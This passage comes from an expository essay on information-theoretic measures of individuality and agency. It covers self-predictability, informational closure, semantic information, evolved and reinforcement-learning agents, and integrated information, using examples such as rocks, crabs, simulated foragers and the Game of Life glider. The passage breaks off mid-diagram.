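The crab's probabilities are the same as the rock's, so all four scores are too. The crab has a self-predictability of 0.783 bits and a heteronomy of 1.5, so anyone who denies that the rock is an agent because outside forces determine where it goes must also deny that the crab is one. Intervening on these two variables doesn't distinguish the crab from the rock either, because moving the crab to another square or planting food affects its next position in the same way that moving the rock or sending a wave affects the rock's.

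If food arrives every day and the crab never misses it, the crab's present square gives no information about its next one. Self-predictability drops to zero and heteronomy rises to the full 3 bits, so the crab looks more like driftwood the more reliably it finds food.

The recorded variables don't capture the differences between the crab and the rock. Unlike a rock, a crab may walk around an obstacle that blocks its path. It also burns energy from food, and dies if it goes without eating for long enough. A measure would have to include some of these differences to distinguish a crab from a rock.

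### Time step and level of detail

The rock's position is under outside control when recorded daily, but an hourly record of the same beach gives the opposite result. If waves are equally likely at any hour and half of all days pass without one, the chance of a wave in a given hour is about 3%. The rock's present square then gives 2.76 bits of information about its square an hour later, and heteronomy is only 0.09 bits. Over a week, the present square gives only 0.0003 bits and heteronomy is 2.98 bits, provided that the record includes the square where the week's last wave left the rock. Pyinya's reply is therefore right about the rock's position over a day or a week but wrong over an hour.

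Short time steps raise the score of almost anything that changes gradually, as they did for the tree. Long steps don't solve the problem, because rocks score best on those. We can predict little about what will be left of a mouse in ten years from its present state, but a rock will probably have the same shape. *ACI#6* defines death as the permanent loss of autonomy, so under this test some rocks would count as having been alive for a billion years.

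Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend choosing a timescale that suits the system's dynamics. For human beings, they suggest a timescale between 100 milliseconds, about the fastest reaction time, and 100 years. This advice is sensible for an observer who already knows that the system is a human being, but it is harder to follow for one who is still looking for agents.

Self-predictability also depends on the level of detail. An observer who notes only which half of the beach the rock is on gets 0.19 bits of daily self-predictability for position, and one who notes only that it is on the beach gets zero. At a much finer level, the rock's atoms vibrate constantly, and an observer who tracked each of them would find much of their motion hard to predict. The lasting shape appears only when the observer counts an enormous number of atomic arrangements as the same shape.

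This grouping, known as coarse-graining, is standard practice in the study of brains. Chang and colleagues point out that the intervals between a neuron's pulses are erratic, while its average firing rate is much steadier, and that such groupings tend to make a system's changes more predictable. Krakauer and colleagues similarly regard slow, coarse-grained variables as better predictors of the near future than the fluctuating parts beneath them. They may well be right that living things exploit this. But finding a level of description at which a system becomes predictable isn't evidence that the system uses that level for anything, since a rock's shape is about as slow and coarse-grained as a variable can be.

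### Closure for free

The waves don't affect the rock's shape, so the transfer entropy from the waves to the shape is zero and the shape is informationally closed. In the Leipzig group's terms, this closure is trivial, because the rock's heteronomy is also zero and its score for non-trivial closure, $A^* - A$, is therefore $3 - 3 = 0$.

Chang and colleagues call closure trivial when system and environment are entirely independent, which they formalize as zero heteronomy implying zero transfer entropy. The verbal definition is fine, but the implication doesn't hold in general. For the observer who recorded only whether a wave came, the heteronomy of the rock's position was zero, but the transfer entropy was 0.717 bits, because knowing about the wave helps predict the rock's next position when its present square is also known. Both quantities must be zero before one can say that the environment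 doesn't affect the system.

The same paper shows that if an observer attaches an isolated, closed process to another system, the combination has no more information about its environment than that system had on its own. A stone with eight possible shapes in a hiker's pocket adds 3 bits to the hiker's self-predictability but nothing to the hiker's knowledge of the trail. This is an advantage of non-trivial closure over plain $A^*$.

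It still doesn't rule out all rocks. Suppose half the stones in a region are round and lie in rivers, and the other half are jagged and lie on mountain slopes. Each stone keeps its shape and stays where it is. A stone's shape then carries 1 bit about its future shape, and so does its location. Once either is known, the other adds no information. Self-predictability and heteronomy are both 1, transfer entropy and $A$ are both 0, and non-trivial closure reaches its maximum for a two-valued variable. The stones do carry a trace of their surroundings, because rivers wear stones smooth, but that doesn't seem enough to count as a model of the river.

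The theory's texts conflict on closure. In the 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues treat a high transfer entropy as a sign that the observer has picked the wrong unit, a collection of poorly integrated parts. In the 2020 paper, they add that when transfer entropy reaches its minimum, the individual is completely insensitive to its environment, belongs to neither the organismal nor the colonial form, and is "not in any real sense adaptive". That describes a rock well and would exclude it from both forms, but the rock's shape gets the highest possible value on the formulas for those forms, $A^*$ and $A$.

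A system can also become closed through its own activity. In *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance*, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) simulate neurons that communicate by brief pulses, and conclude that networks can bring about informational closure by avoiding stimuli. A rock does nothing to bring about its closure, but the final transfer entropy would be zero both for the rock's shape and for a network that had completely shut out its surroundings. To tell them apart, an observer would have to watch the closure develop, or disturb the network and see whether it recovers.

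### What a defender can say

The simplest defence is to accept that a rock is an individual but deny that it is an agent. This is consistent with ordinary language, since we count rocks and recognise the same one again. But it creates a serious problem for *ACI#6*, which uses one standard for both individuality and agency. It also creates a problem for Krakauer and colleagues, whose 2014 preprint calls individuality "a signature of life" and imagines visitors to an exoplanet looking for it in order to find life. If rocks are individuals, that search would pick them out too.

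$A^*$ can be calculated for a rock as readily as for a cell, because its only input is a list of probabilities. It therefore doesn't exclude rocks, even though Krakauer and colleagues say that individuals are best thought of as dynamical processes and not as stationary objects. The 2014 preprint offers a more practical filter, the expectation that organisms will typically change quickly relative to their environments. A rock on a beach fails that test, but so does a dormant seed.

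Another defence is to require active error correction. Alongside their measures, Krakauer and colleagues set out a "robustness requirement" that whatever generates the observations must be able to correct errors to some degree, as in homeostasis, where a mechanism monitors internal states and keeps deviations small. They say this self-preserving quality separates biological phenomena from merely physical ones. The requirement comes much closer to addressing the reader's worry than the measures do, because a chipped rock doesn't repair itself as cut skin does.

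However, the requirement fits awkwardly with self-predictability. Suppose a rock and a patch of skin each receive one of eight equally common scratches, and the skin heals completely before the next observation. The rock's present scratch predicts its next state perfectly, giving 3 bits of mutual information, but the skin's scratch gives none because the next state is always unmarked skin. Repair destroys information about the damage, which lowers the skin's $A^*$.

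Repair can also protect information. Suppose a system stores a single 0 or 1 in three copies, each of which flips with probability 0.1 at every step. Without repair, the three copies together carry at most 0.025 bits about the original value after ten steps. If the system resets all three copies to the majority value after each step, they carry 0.24 bits. Repair therefore raises the score for whatever the system is preserving, at least when the surroundings are noisy enough to threaten it. A defender of the test could increase the noise and check whether self-predictability holds up.

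A piece of granite would also do well on that check, because it is hard. To tell repair from hardness, someone has to cause a deviation and see whether it shrinks. Krakauer and colleagues give no formula for robustness, and they describe it as a property of the mechanism, separate from the three measures. Once robustness is required, it is the main reason the rock is excluded, and self-predictability contributes little. A thermostat would also meet the requirement, since it monitors a temperature and corrects it.

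The remaining option is to add another condition to the test. Influence on the environment, the extra quantity Bourrat wanted for evolutionary transitions, isn't enough, because a rock in a stream changes the flow around it. A Markov blanket, a boundary that makes inside and outside statistically independent once its state is known, may not be enough either, because a rock's surface might qualify as one. A more promising condition is how a system uses information about its surroundings.

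Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish autonomous agents from structures that maintain themselves passively. Autonomous agents typically acquire information about their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them in existence. Their example of a passive structure is the pattern of circulating cells that forms in a fluid between a hot and a cold surface whenever the conditions are right. A rock needs even less from its surroundings, and swapping rocks between fields would hardly change how long they last.

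## A food-seeking organism: information that keeps the system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert ask which correlations with its environment a system needs to keep existing. They call these semantic information because they matter to the system. Syntactic information includes all correlations, whether or not they are useful. A bird's memory of where it buried its seeds is semantic information, while a match between the mud on its feet and the soil it last stood on is probably only syntactic.

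Economists and statisticians often value information by how much it helps someone reach a goal, such as profit, but then whoever sets the goal also supplies the meaning. Some philosophers of biology look to natural selection instead. For them, a small black spot in a frog's field of view refers to a fly because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that would also cover things with no evolutionary past, such as a synthetic cell, so theirs depends only on how the system and its environment behave from now on. (*The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* later took up their approach and put evolution back in.)

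### Viability and scrambling

The observer starts by choosing a system, an environment, a time span $\tau$ and a starting distribution. The method also needs a viability function, a number for how far the system still exists at the end of the time span. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

$$V = -H(S_\tau)$$

An organism's atoms can form far more dead arrangements than living ones. By one estimate, all the possible arrangements for the bacterium *E. coli* outnumber the living ones by a factor of about $2^{46,000,000}$. When viable states are this rare, a system whose probability is spread over many states is unlikely to be in a viable one. For example, if a system has $2^{1000}$ possible states, of which $2^{100}$ are viable, and an entropy of 550 bits, its chance of being viable is at most about one half.

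They acknowledge that although high entropy means the system is probably not viable, low entropy doesn't mean that it is viable, or even that it is still the same kind of thing. They point out that "both a rhinoceros and a human have low entropy".

Higher viability also lowers the limit on self-predictability, which can't exceed the entropy of the system's later state and so can't exceed $-V$. The population of rocks with eight shapes had 3 bits of self-predictability, and its viability on the same variable is −3. A population of identical rocks has the highest possible viability, 0, and no self-predictability.

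To find out which correlations matter, the observer breaks them and watches what happens. A full scrambling keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random, so the starting distribution $P(s_0,e_0)$ becomes $P(s_0)P(e_0)$. The scrambled and unscrambled worlds then run under the same dynamics until time $\tau$. The value of information is the difference in viability:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

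It can be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would survive better if its information were scrambled.

The value doesn't show which correlations contribute to viability. Suppose a system carries 1 bit about which of two places holds its food, and another 1,000 bits that never affect its survival. Partially scrambling the correlations can separate the useful bit from the rest. The observer sorts the environment's states into groups and lets the system's starting state depend only on the group. The stored semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information preserved by any grouping that leaves viability unchanged, which is 1 bit here. Dividing it by the total mutual information gives the semantic efficiency, here 1/1,001.

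Stored semantic information covers only the information the system has at the start. To measure information that arrives later, the observer keeps the starting distribution unchanged and scrambles the transfer entropy from environment to system at every step. The smallest transfer entropy that preserves viability is the observed semantic information. A bacterium that keeps sampling a chemical gradient and swimming towards food has a lot of this information.

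### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the value of information with three thought experiments. They imagine swapping rocks between fields and waiting a year. About as many rocks crumble as would have without the swap, so the value is very low. They then move hurricanes to other parts of the summertime Caribbean, where the sea is also warm and the atmosphere also cool, and wait an hour. Unlike a rock, a hurricane lasts only while energy flows through it, but any patch of warm sea can supply the energy, so the value is again low. Finally, they take birds that remember where they hid food, put them in random forests, and wait a year. The birds can't find their food and more of them die, so the value is high.

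The birds and the hurricanes have different waiting times, and the birds' score depends on how long the wait is. An hour after the move, nearly all the birds would still be alive, so they would score about as low as the hurricanes. The hurricanes would score low even after a year, because no hurricane lasts that long in any sea.

Scrambling handles several cases that the earlier measures got wrong. A rock's shape could get the maximum score for self-predictability, but this test measures the effect of breaking the link between the rock and its field, which is almost nothing. The round river stones and jagged mountain stones were a harder case, because their shapes carried a real bit of information about their surroundings and they got the top score for non-trivial closure. But if we pair the stones and places at random, every stone is still the same shape a year later. That bit is therefore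 syntactic, and the stones' semantic information is zero.

The rock and the crab on the beach scored the same on all four earlier measures. Scrambling distinguishes them if the observer also records whether the crab is alive. A crab that walks to squares unrelated to where the food lands will probably starve, but a rock continues to exist even if its movements are unrelated to the waves.

### The simulated forager

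Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in a row of five places, with one unit of food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle, at place 3, with a satiation level of 5. It carries a target, which in the unscrambled world is always the food's location. At each step it moves towards the target, and it eats if it comes within one place of the food. Otherwise its satiation drops by one level, and it dies at level 0.

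Since the target always matches the food's location, the mutual information at the start is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Some of this is useless. If the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it immediately, whatever its target. It only needs to distinguish food at place 1, food at place 5 and food anywhere in between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the stored semantic information is

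$$\tfrac15\log_2 5 + \tfrac15\log_2 5 + \tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53 = 0.464 + 0.464 + 0.442 = 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

and the semantic efficiency is $1.37/2.32$, or about 0.6.

Any grouping that preserves less information than this costs lives. The rules are simple enough to work out how many by hand:

| What the target still depends on | Bits preserved | Agents dead after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| The exact place | 2.32 | 0% |
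| Place 1, place 5 or in between | 1.37 | 0% |
| At an end or in between | 0.97 | 20% |
| At place 5 or not | 0.72 | 10% |
| Nothing | 0 | 24% |

An agent with 0.97 bits of information goes to the wrong end half the time when its food is at one of the ends. An agent with 0.72 bits always finds food at place 5. When the food is elsewhere, it picks a target at random from places 1 to 4, and half of those targets let it reach food at place 1. The agent with less information therefore starves half as often, so the amount of information an agent has is a poor guide to how much that information helps it survive.

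Kolchinsky and Wolpert report a value of information of about 22.1 bits after five steps. The size of this figure comes mostly from the internal entropy they assigned to the dead state. They set it at 100 bits because there are many more ways of being dead than alive, so each percentage point of extra mortality accounts for roughly 1 bit. The 24% in the last row would account for about 24 bits, close to the simulated result. If they had chosen 1,000 bits, the value would have been about ten times as high for the same agent and the same number of deaths.

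The same assumption affects the thermodynamic multiplier, which is the value of the information divided by the mutual information. The multiplier is about 9.5 here, and is meant to measure the benefit of the information relative to the minimum energy needed to acquire it. The semantic efficiency of 0.6 is more robust because it depends only on which distinctions affect survival.

### Semantic information as a definition of agency

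Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information something has, the more of an autonomous agent it is. They leave open whether to use the amount, the value or the multiplier, but the choice can change the result. In a second simulation, the agent moved *away* from its target. It had the same mutual information (2.32 bits), semantic information (1.37 bits) and efficiency as the food-seeking agent, but its value of information was about −13.7 bits. By value, this food-avoiding agent would be less of an agent than a rock, although by amount it would be as much of an agent as the food-seeking one.

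In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) found a similar gap in a control task. A controller senses a random 0 or 1, passes it along internally and acts. It succeeds if the response outside matches the original value. The sensor and the actuator each make errors 10% of the time, and the internal link 5% of the time. A controller that passes the signal on unchanged succeeds in 78.8% of cases. One that inverts the signal carries the same amount of information through each link but succeeds in 21.2%.

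They also prove that this kind of regulation requires information. If the signal has no other route to the response, a controller with a 78.8% success rate must carry at least 0.25 bits through each link. But the amount of information isn't enough to determine whether a controller is regulating anything or making it worse. That requires comparing outcomes, as the value of information does.

But the value of information measures only how much the information helps a system survive. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend its hive usually dies. If we scrambled the bee's information about where the bear is, the bee would probably live longer, so the information has a negative value for the bee, even though the attack looks like a clear case of action. The value might well be positive if an observer chose the hive as the system instead, but an observer who doesn't yet know where the agents are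 has no reason to prefer the hive to the bee.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that continued existence is almost always necessary for achieving anything else, so a good viability function captures what nearly all goals have in common. This is a reasonable argument for using viability as a common starting point, but a less convincing one for ranking agents by viability alone, because the bee is one of the exceptions.

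Requiring stored semantic information doesn't rule out every rock, either. In a collection of boulders where half are rock salt in a desert and half are granite in a rainy valley, each boulder's material carries 1 bit about its location. If we pair boulders and locations at random, a quarter of the boulders will be salt in the rain, and these will dissolve. All of that 1 bit is then semantic, and the boulders have an efficiency of 100%, higher than the forager's. The material matches the location because any salt in the valley would have dissolved long ago, not because the salt did anything to stay dry.

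Observed semantic information avoids this mistake. As long as the boulders stay where they are, their surroundings provide no new information about what they will do next, so there is no transfer entropy to scramble. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that the literature on autonomous agents mainly discusses information acquired through ongoing interaction, and the boulder example is a good reason to prefer that kind in a test of agency. But such a test would miss the information a bird uses when it lives on its memory of where it hid its food, because that information is stored, as the boulders' is.

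### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a richer model in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their forager crosses a two-dimensional world at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. It turns toward food it senses within a distance $R$ and collects any food within a smaller distance $r$. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. To scramble the forager's information, the researchers added random error to the direction it sets off in, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

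A little noise made almost no difference, but beyond a certain point the expected lifetime fell sharply. The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that sets off at an angle $\theta$ from food at distance $R$ will pass within $R\sin\theta$ of it, so it can't miss if its largest possible error keeps that distance below its reach, $r$. If it can sense food ten times as far away as it can reach, it can be off by about 6 degrees to either side and still get the food. Specifying a direction this precisely takes about 5 bits, and further precision helps very little. The threshold stayed the same when the foragers used other search strategies, such as wandering at random until they sensed food.

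The plateau isn't perfectly flat, because a forager that aims slightly wrong has to travel slightly further. The 2018 definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so taken literally it would count every bit as semantic. Sowinski and colleagues instead look for the point where an extra bit adds most to the expected lifetime. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which applies the measure to bacteria following chemical gradients, requires only that viability not fall significantly. Both changes are sensible, but they make the number of semantic bits depend partly on how much loss the researcher is willing to ignore.

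Work on bacteria also supports the emphasis on incoming information. According to a talk by Maurizio Magarini, reported in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), bacteria following gradients don't need maximal mutual information to survive as well as possible, and their viability is more closely related to transfer entropy than to mutual information.

The two-dimensional model also reveals a problem with the proposed definition of agency, because semantic information depends on how much a system needs its information as well as how well it uses it. A fast enough forager runs into so much food that it is effectively immortal even with a useless sensor. It still senses food and steers towards it, but the information no longer affects its survival, so its semantic information falls to almost nothing. A tiger in a zoo is in a similar position, since its keepers will feed it whether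 or not it can find prey.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, are more optimistic. They argue that living things differ from most of the non-living world in actively using information to stay viable, and they hope to use this to study the origin of life and to look for life elsewhere. But they list networks of coupled oscillators (idealised clocks that pull one another into step) among the systems with semantic thresholds. If such a network has semantic information, having some can't be enough for agency, and the theory needs a minimum amount or a further condition. Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves call a high level of semantic information necessary for life, "though perhaps not sufficient".

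### The choices left to the observer

Published accounts differ on where viability comes from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write that it is "exogenously determined by the scientist", though they hope that someone can eventually derive it from the system's own dynamics. Sowinski and colleagues describe it as "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues call it an emergent property of the dynamics. Kolchinsky is also a co-author of the latter two papers.

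In practice, researchers choose a viability function to suit the problem. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses the probability that the system is in a chosen set of states. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* proposes scoring synthetic cells, which aren't alive, on whether they complete predefined tasks. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) holds that different situations call for different kinds of viability. This flexibility is useful in engineering, but when viability means completing a task the designer set, the goal comes from outside the system, as it did in the economists' approach that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

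The result can also depend on the time span. In the five-place world, no agent can starve before the fifth step, so almost none of the 22.1 bits would appear after four steps. There was only one unit of food, so by the tenth step almost every agent should be dead even without scrambling, and the value should be close to zero again.

The starting distribution matters just as much. Suppose the food is always at one end or the other, with equal probability. The same agent then has 1 bit of mutual information, all of it semantic, and scrambling kills half the agents instead of 24%. If the food and the target are both always at place 1, only one pairing is possible, so scrambling changes nothing and the agent has no semantic information, even though it always finds its food.

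Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose to make these choices more objective by searching for the ones that maximise semantic information. An observer could find the starting distribution under which a system benefits most from its information, and search over time spans and boundaries in the same way. In principle, this would identify agents automatically. They leave the search, and the choice of which measure to maximise, for future work.

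The agent's boundary matters even in the paper's own example. Suppose the observer counts the agent's target as part of the environment, as if it were written on a note that the agent carries. What remains of the agent always starts at place 3 with a satiation level of 5. A system with only one starting state can't carry information about anything, so the agent's stored semantic information falls from 1.37 bits to zero, although it moves, eats and starves exactly as before. Its observed semantic information becomes positive because it now has to read its target from the environment.

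A search would also take a lot of computation. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) studied a model planet on which black daisies warm the surface and white daisies cool it. The model has only four variables (the two daisy populations, the temperature and the star's brightness), but these allow 14 ways of dividing the world into agent and environment. Sowinski and colleagues chose the daisies as the agent, as the Gaia hypothesis suggests, and measured viability as the share of habitable land the daisies cover.

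They also left out the scrambling, because trying every intervention is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems. Instead, they compared viability with mutual information across simulations. Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits of mutual information, though they don't claim to have found a strict semantic threshold. Part of this pattern was guaranteed, because once the daisies have died out, for whatever reason, their populations are always zero and can't carry information about the temperature or the star.

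As of October 2026, LuValle and colleagues still have the experimenter specify the boundary, and they name robustness across plausible boundaries as a criterion for future work.

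## Evolved digital agents: what the measures track

The switches, the crab and the forager followed rules that someone had written. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) applies the measures to simulated agents whose networks evolved by mutation and selection. Each network is made of binary units: four or five sensors that can read the surroundings, up to four hidden units that process what the sensors read, and three motors that move the agent. A genome encodes which units connect and what logic each one follows.

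The agents evolved to follow a path with symbols at its turns. In the no-memory condition, 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right. In the two-symbol condition, the meanings were random in each trial, so it helped an agent to work out and remember what each symbol meant. The meanings were also random in the four-symbol condition.

Albantakis ran evolution 50 times in each condition and took one agent from the last generation of every run. She compared the 97 agents that completed every path: 50 from the no-memory condition, 31 from the two-symbol condition and 16 from the four-symbol condition. Since all 97 could do the task, differences in their scores had to come mainly from the condition or from how each network did it.

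### Self-prediction as a measure of variety

Albantakis estimated the probabilities from recordings of the agents at work, so the ensemble is the set of moments an agent passes through on these paths. The networks contain no randomness. If the present state fully determines the next one, knowing it leaves no uncertainty about what follows, so $A^*$ equals the entropy of the next state, $H(S_{t+1})$. The score then depends only on how many different states the agent visits and how evenly it visits them. Across the 97 agents, self-predictability and entropy had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation isn't perfect, presumably because the sensors count as part of the system here and their next values depend on the path.

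The problem of the eight rock shapes recurs here, except that the variety now comes from one agent's activity. If a network's four binary hidden units counted repeatedly from 0 to 15 and ignored the path, the mutual information between their present and future states would be 4 bits, the maximum for four such units.

For conditional self-predictability, Albantakis used the last four sensor readings in place of the environment, since the environment affects the network only through its sensors. The system now includes only the hidden and motor units. Because there is no randomness, this score also reduces to an uncertainty, here the uncertainty about the next hidden and motor states given those four readings. The counting network would still score 4 bits.

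The evolved agents scored close to 0 in the no-memory condition and about 1 bit in the other two, with very little variation within each condition. Albantakis concludes that the measure reflects the demands of the task more than the properties of individual agents. The measure still correlated at 0.85 with self-predictability across all agents, but much of that correlation must come from the gap between conditions.

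She suggests that in the two-symbol condition the bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left. Four symbols ought to require more memory, but none of the 16 successful agents used both of the sensors that read the symbols. Two of these agents used neither, so their bit must record something other than a symbol's meaning, perhaps a direction they had already tried.

The bit also depends on how far back the observer looks. An agent learns a symbol's meaning through its sensors, so a long enough sensor record would include the moment it learned that meaning, and the score could fall to zero. Albantakis warns that with a very long record the measure may pick up only random noise in the units. These networks have no noise, so an observer who knew a network's starting state and all its inputs could reconstruct everything it did. She argues that memory frees a system from its immediate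 surroundings and shouldn't be discounted altogether. That seems right, since otherwise anything an agent had learned from experience would count against its autonomy.

### Interventions and the causes of actions

The interventional version of the conditional measure replaces the recorded sensor readings with random ones, with every combination equally likely. Its correlation with the observed version was 0.70, and it varied much more among agents in the same condition. Two networks can behave alike on the path and still respond differently to inputs that the path never produces. Some of those inputs make little sense, such as a reading that the agent is both on the path and off it, so part of the variation may come from situations that no agent could encounter.

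None of these scores shows whether the agent's internal states affect what it does. Albantakis therefore also calculated how much the hidden units contribute to the direct causes of the motor states. For each movement, the method finds the preceding sensor and hidden states that best account for it, measures the strength of that causal link, and divides that strength between the sensor and hidden units.

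The hidden units' share varied widely within every condition and didn't correlate with any of the other autonomy measures. One no-memory agent had a high share but a low interventional score, while another had a low share and a moderate interventional score. A network can have a lot of internal activity while its sensors largely control its movements, so a high self-prediction score is poor evidence that a system's actions originate inside it.

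An experiment with a different task suggests that the share does measure something useful. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved similar networks to catch small falling blocks and avoid larger ones. When they removed one of the two sensors, the hidden units' share rose, as expected if agents must make up for missing input with memory. When they kept both sensors but made the blocks harder to classify, the share didn't rise. The one-sensor result comes from the 11 of 50 populations that evolved to succeed at least 80% of the time.

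### Agents that learn from rewards

Evolution fixed the wiring of these networks before anyone measured them. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (2022), Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues instead tracked the 2008 measures while agents learned by trial and error. They also used partial information decomposition to split the scores into unique, shared and synergistic information.

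In one task, the agent had to reproduce the repeating sequence 2, 1, 1. Before each repetition, a random draw determined whether the agent would see the symbols or have to rely on memory. Ingel and colleagues used 11 probabilities of hiding the sequence and trained 30 agents at each. They treated the state of the network's memory as the state of the system.

When the sequence was hidden 90% of the time, the information shared by memory and environment had a correlation of 0.92 with success. When it was hidden only 10% of the time, the correlation was −0.07, because an agent that can see the sequence doesn't need to remember it. The agent can't influence the sequence, so under the 2008 rule, the recommended autonomy score is conditional self-predictability, which leaves out the shared information that tracked success when the sequence was mostly hidden.

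Ingel and colleagues also expected unique information to show how much an agent relied on its memory, and therefore how well it would cope with false observations. They replaced some of the visible symbols with wrong ones and compared the agents' success with their unique information. The correlation was only 0.36 at the 90% level and slightly negative at the 10% level.

In the other task, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and collected food from the corners. Scores based on its position were hard to interpret, so the researchers defined its state as the set of corners it was heading for. This is sensible, but it builds the agent's apparent goal into the data before anyone measures autonomy.

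Both autonomy measures fell as the agent approached the best possible strategy. When food stayed available long enough that chasing it was always worthwhile, unique information ended at zero, because the food's location determined where the agent would go. Ingel and colleagues suggest that optimal behaviour is more restrictive and allows less autonomy. One could also conclude, as with the crab that never missed its food, that an agent scores lower on these measures for responding well to its surroundings.

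They leave open whether synergy should count towards autonomy, but suspect that unique information, which only the system has, is a better guide. Using unique information alone would lower the mixer's score from 1 bit to 0. It would also score the controller below the keeper, so they suggest using shared information for agents that control their environment.

### Integrated information

Albantakis also measured integrated information ($\Phi$), from Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness. Roughly, $\Phi$ measures how far a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate it, researchers compare ways of cutting the system into parts and find the cut that makes the least difference to these constraints. $\Phi$ is the size of that difference, so it is zero if some cut makes no difference.

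Self-predictability can't distinguish an integrated pair of switches from two unrelated ones. Two of the keeper switches from earlier, with no connections between them, have a combined self-predictability of $2 \times 0.531 = 1.06$ bits. If they are rewired so that each copies the *other's* value with probability 0.9, instead of keeping its own, their self-predictability is still 1.06 bits. But only the rewired pair is integrated, because cutting the connections between its switches destroys all of its self-prediction.

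$\Phi$ is also zero for a purely feed-forward network, in which signals pass from one layer to the next and never return. Tononi and Koch (2014) explain in *Consciousness* that such a network's input comes from outside and its output affects nothing within it.

All 97 of Albantakis's agents had at least one hidden unit that fed back into itself, which is enough to store a bit. But $\Phi$ requires loops *between* units, and many of the agents had none. Agents with and without such loops completed every path in all three conditions, so the task, including the memory it required, could be done with zero integrated information. $\Phi$ also showed no clear correlation with transfer entropy or non-trivial closure.

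Integrated information ($\Phi$) has technical problems as a scale of autonomy. The number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the size of the network, so exact calculations are feasible only for very small ones. $\Phi$ can also drop sharply after a tiny change to the network, and it would be strange for an agent to lose most of its autonomy that way. In a four-unit network from *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), $\Phi$ is 1.13 bits at one setting and falls to 0.33 if a single unit becomes even slightly less reliable. This happens because the calculation selects a cut by the loss per severed connection, but $\Phi$ is the total loss, so a tiny change can switch the calculation to a cut with a very different total.

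Studies of larger learning agents use related measures that are easier to estimate, and their results are mixed. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one such measure aligns with and predicts the final reward of reinforcement-learning agents. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) compares trained networks with untrained ones, using agents that learned to predict and received no rewards. Most of the integration score came from the recurrent architecture, and learning lowered the score. A high score in a trained agent therefore means little without an untrained network for comparison.

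### Same behaviour, different wiring

Albantakis argues that two agents that behave identically can differ widely in autonomy if only one of them is integrated, because autonomy depends on a system's mechanisms and not just on its observed behavior. In her earlier essay *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), she compares two evolved networks that solve the same task perfectly. She calls them equally intelligent but attributes causal autonomy only to integrated groups of units.

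The unfolding argument, from the debate about consciousness, leads to the opposite answer. According to this argument, a feed-forward network can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any network with loops, so behaviour can never show that the loops matter. He and colleagues give an exact example over a fixed delay, in which a recurrent network has a $\Phi$ of 0.28 bits and a feed-forward chain has a $\Phi$ of zero. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two.

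In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) construct a feed-forward system that matches an integrated one in behaviour and state for state, without being any larger. They propose that a measure of consciousness should give the same result for both. Self-predictability would meet this requirement for such a pair, because renaming a system's states doesn't change the mutual information between its present and future states. $\Phi$ fails because it depends on how each state is divided among the units.

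Defenders of internal structure can reply that the difference is real and that an experimenter can detect it. In He and colleagues' example, recording a single interior unit is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that unfolding establishes equivalence at a system's boundary, not in its mechanism. But these points show only that the two systems differ, not that they differ in autonomy.

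Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, adds that the unfolding argument leaves out first-person experience, which can validate what healthy adults report. Whatever its merits for consciousness, that reply doesn't help with a path-following network, which has no reports to validate. If two agents would act alike in every possible situation, calling one more autonomous doesn't help us predict what either will do.

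There is a better case for measuring internal structure when the question is where an agent ends, because it can reveal that an observer has grouped two unrelated systems together. These experiments didn't test that use, because the researchers decided in advance which units made up the agent, as Juel and colleagues acknowledge. If the researchers had used $\Phi$ to draw the boundary, they would have excluded every sensor and motor, because only hidden units can form loops with one another. They would have found no agent in the networks without such loops, even though those networks completed every path.

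## A glider in the Game of Life: an agent that changes its parts

Albantakis's networks kept the same units for as long as they ran, but an animal's parts change because it moves around and replaces its atoms as it eats and breathes. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, contains a much simpler object, the glider, whose parts also change.

The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each live or dead, which all update at the same moment. A live cell with two or three live cells among its eight neighbours stays alive. Any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Under these rules, a five-cell pattern called the glider changes like this:

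```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
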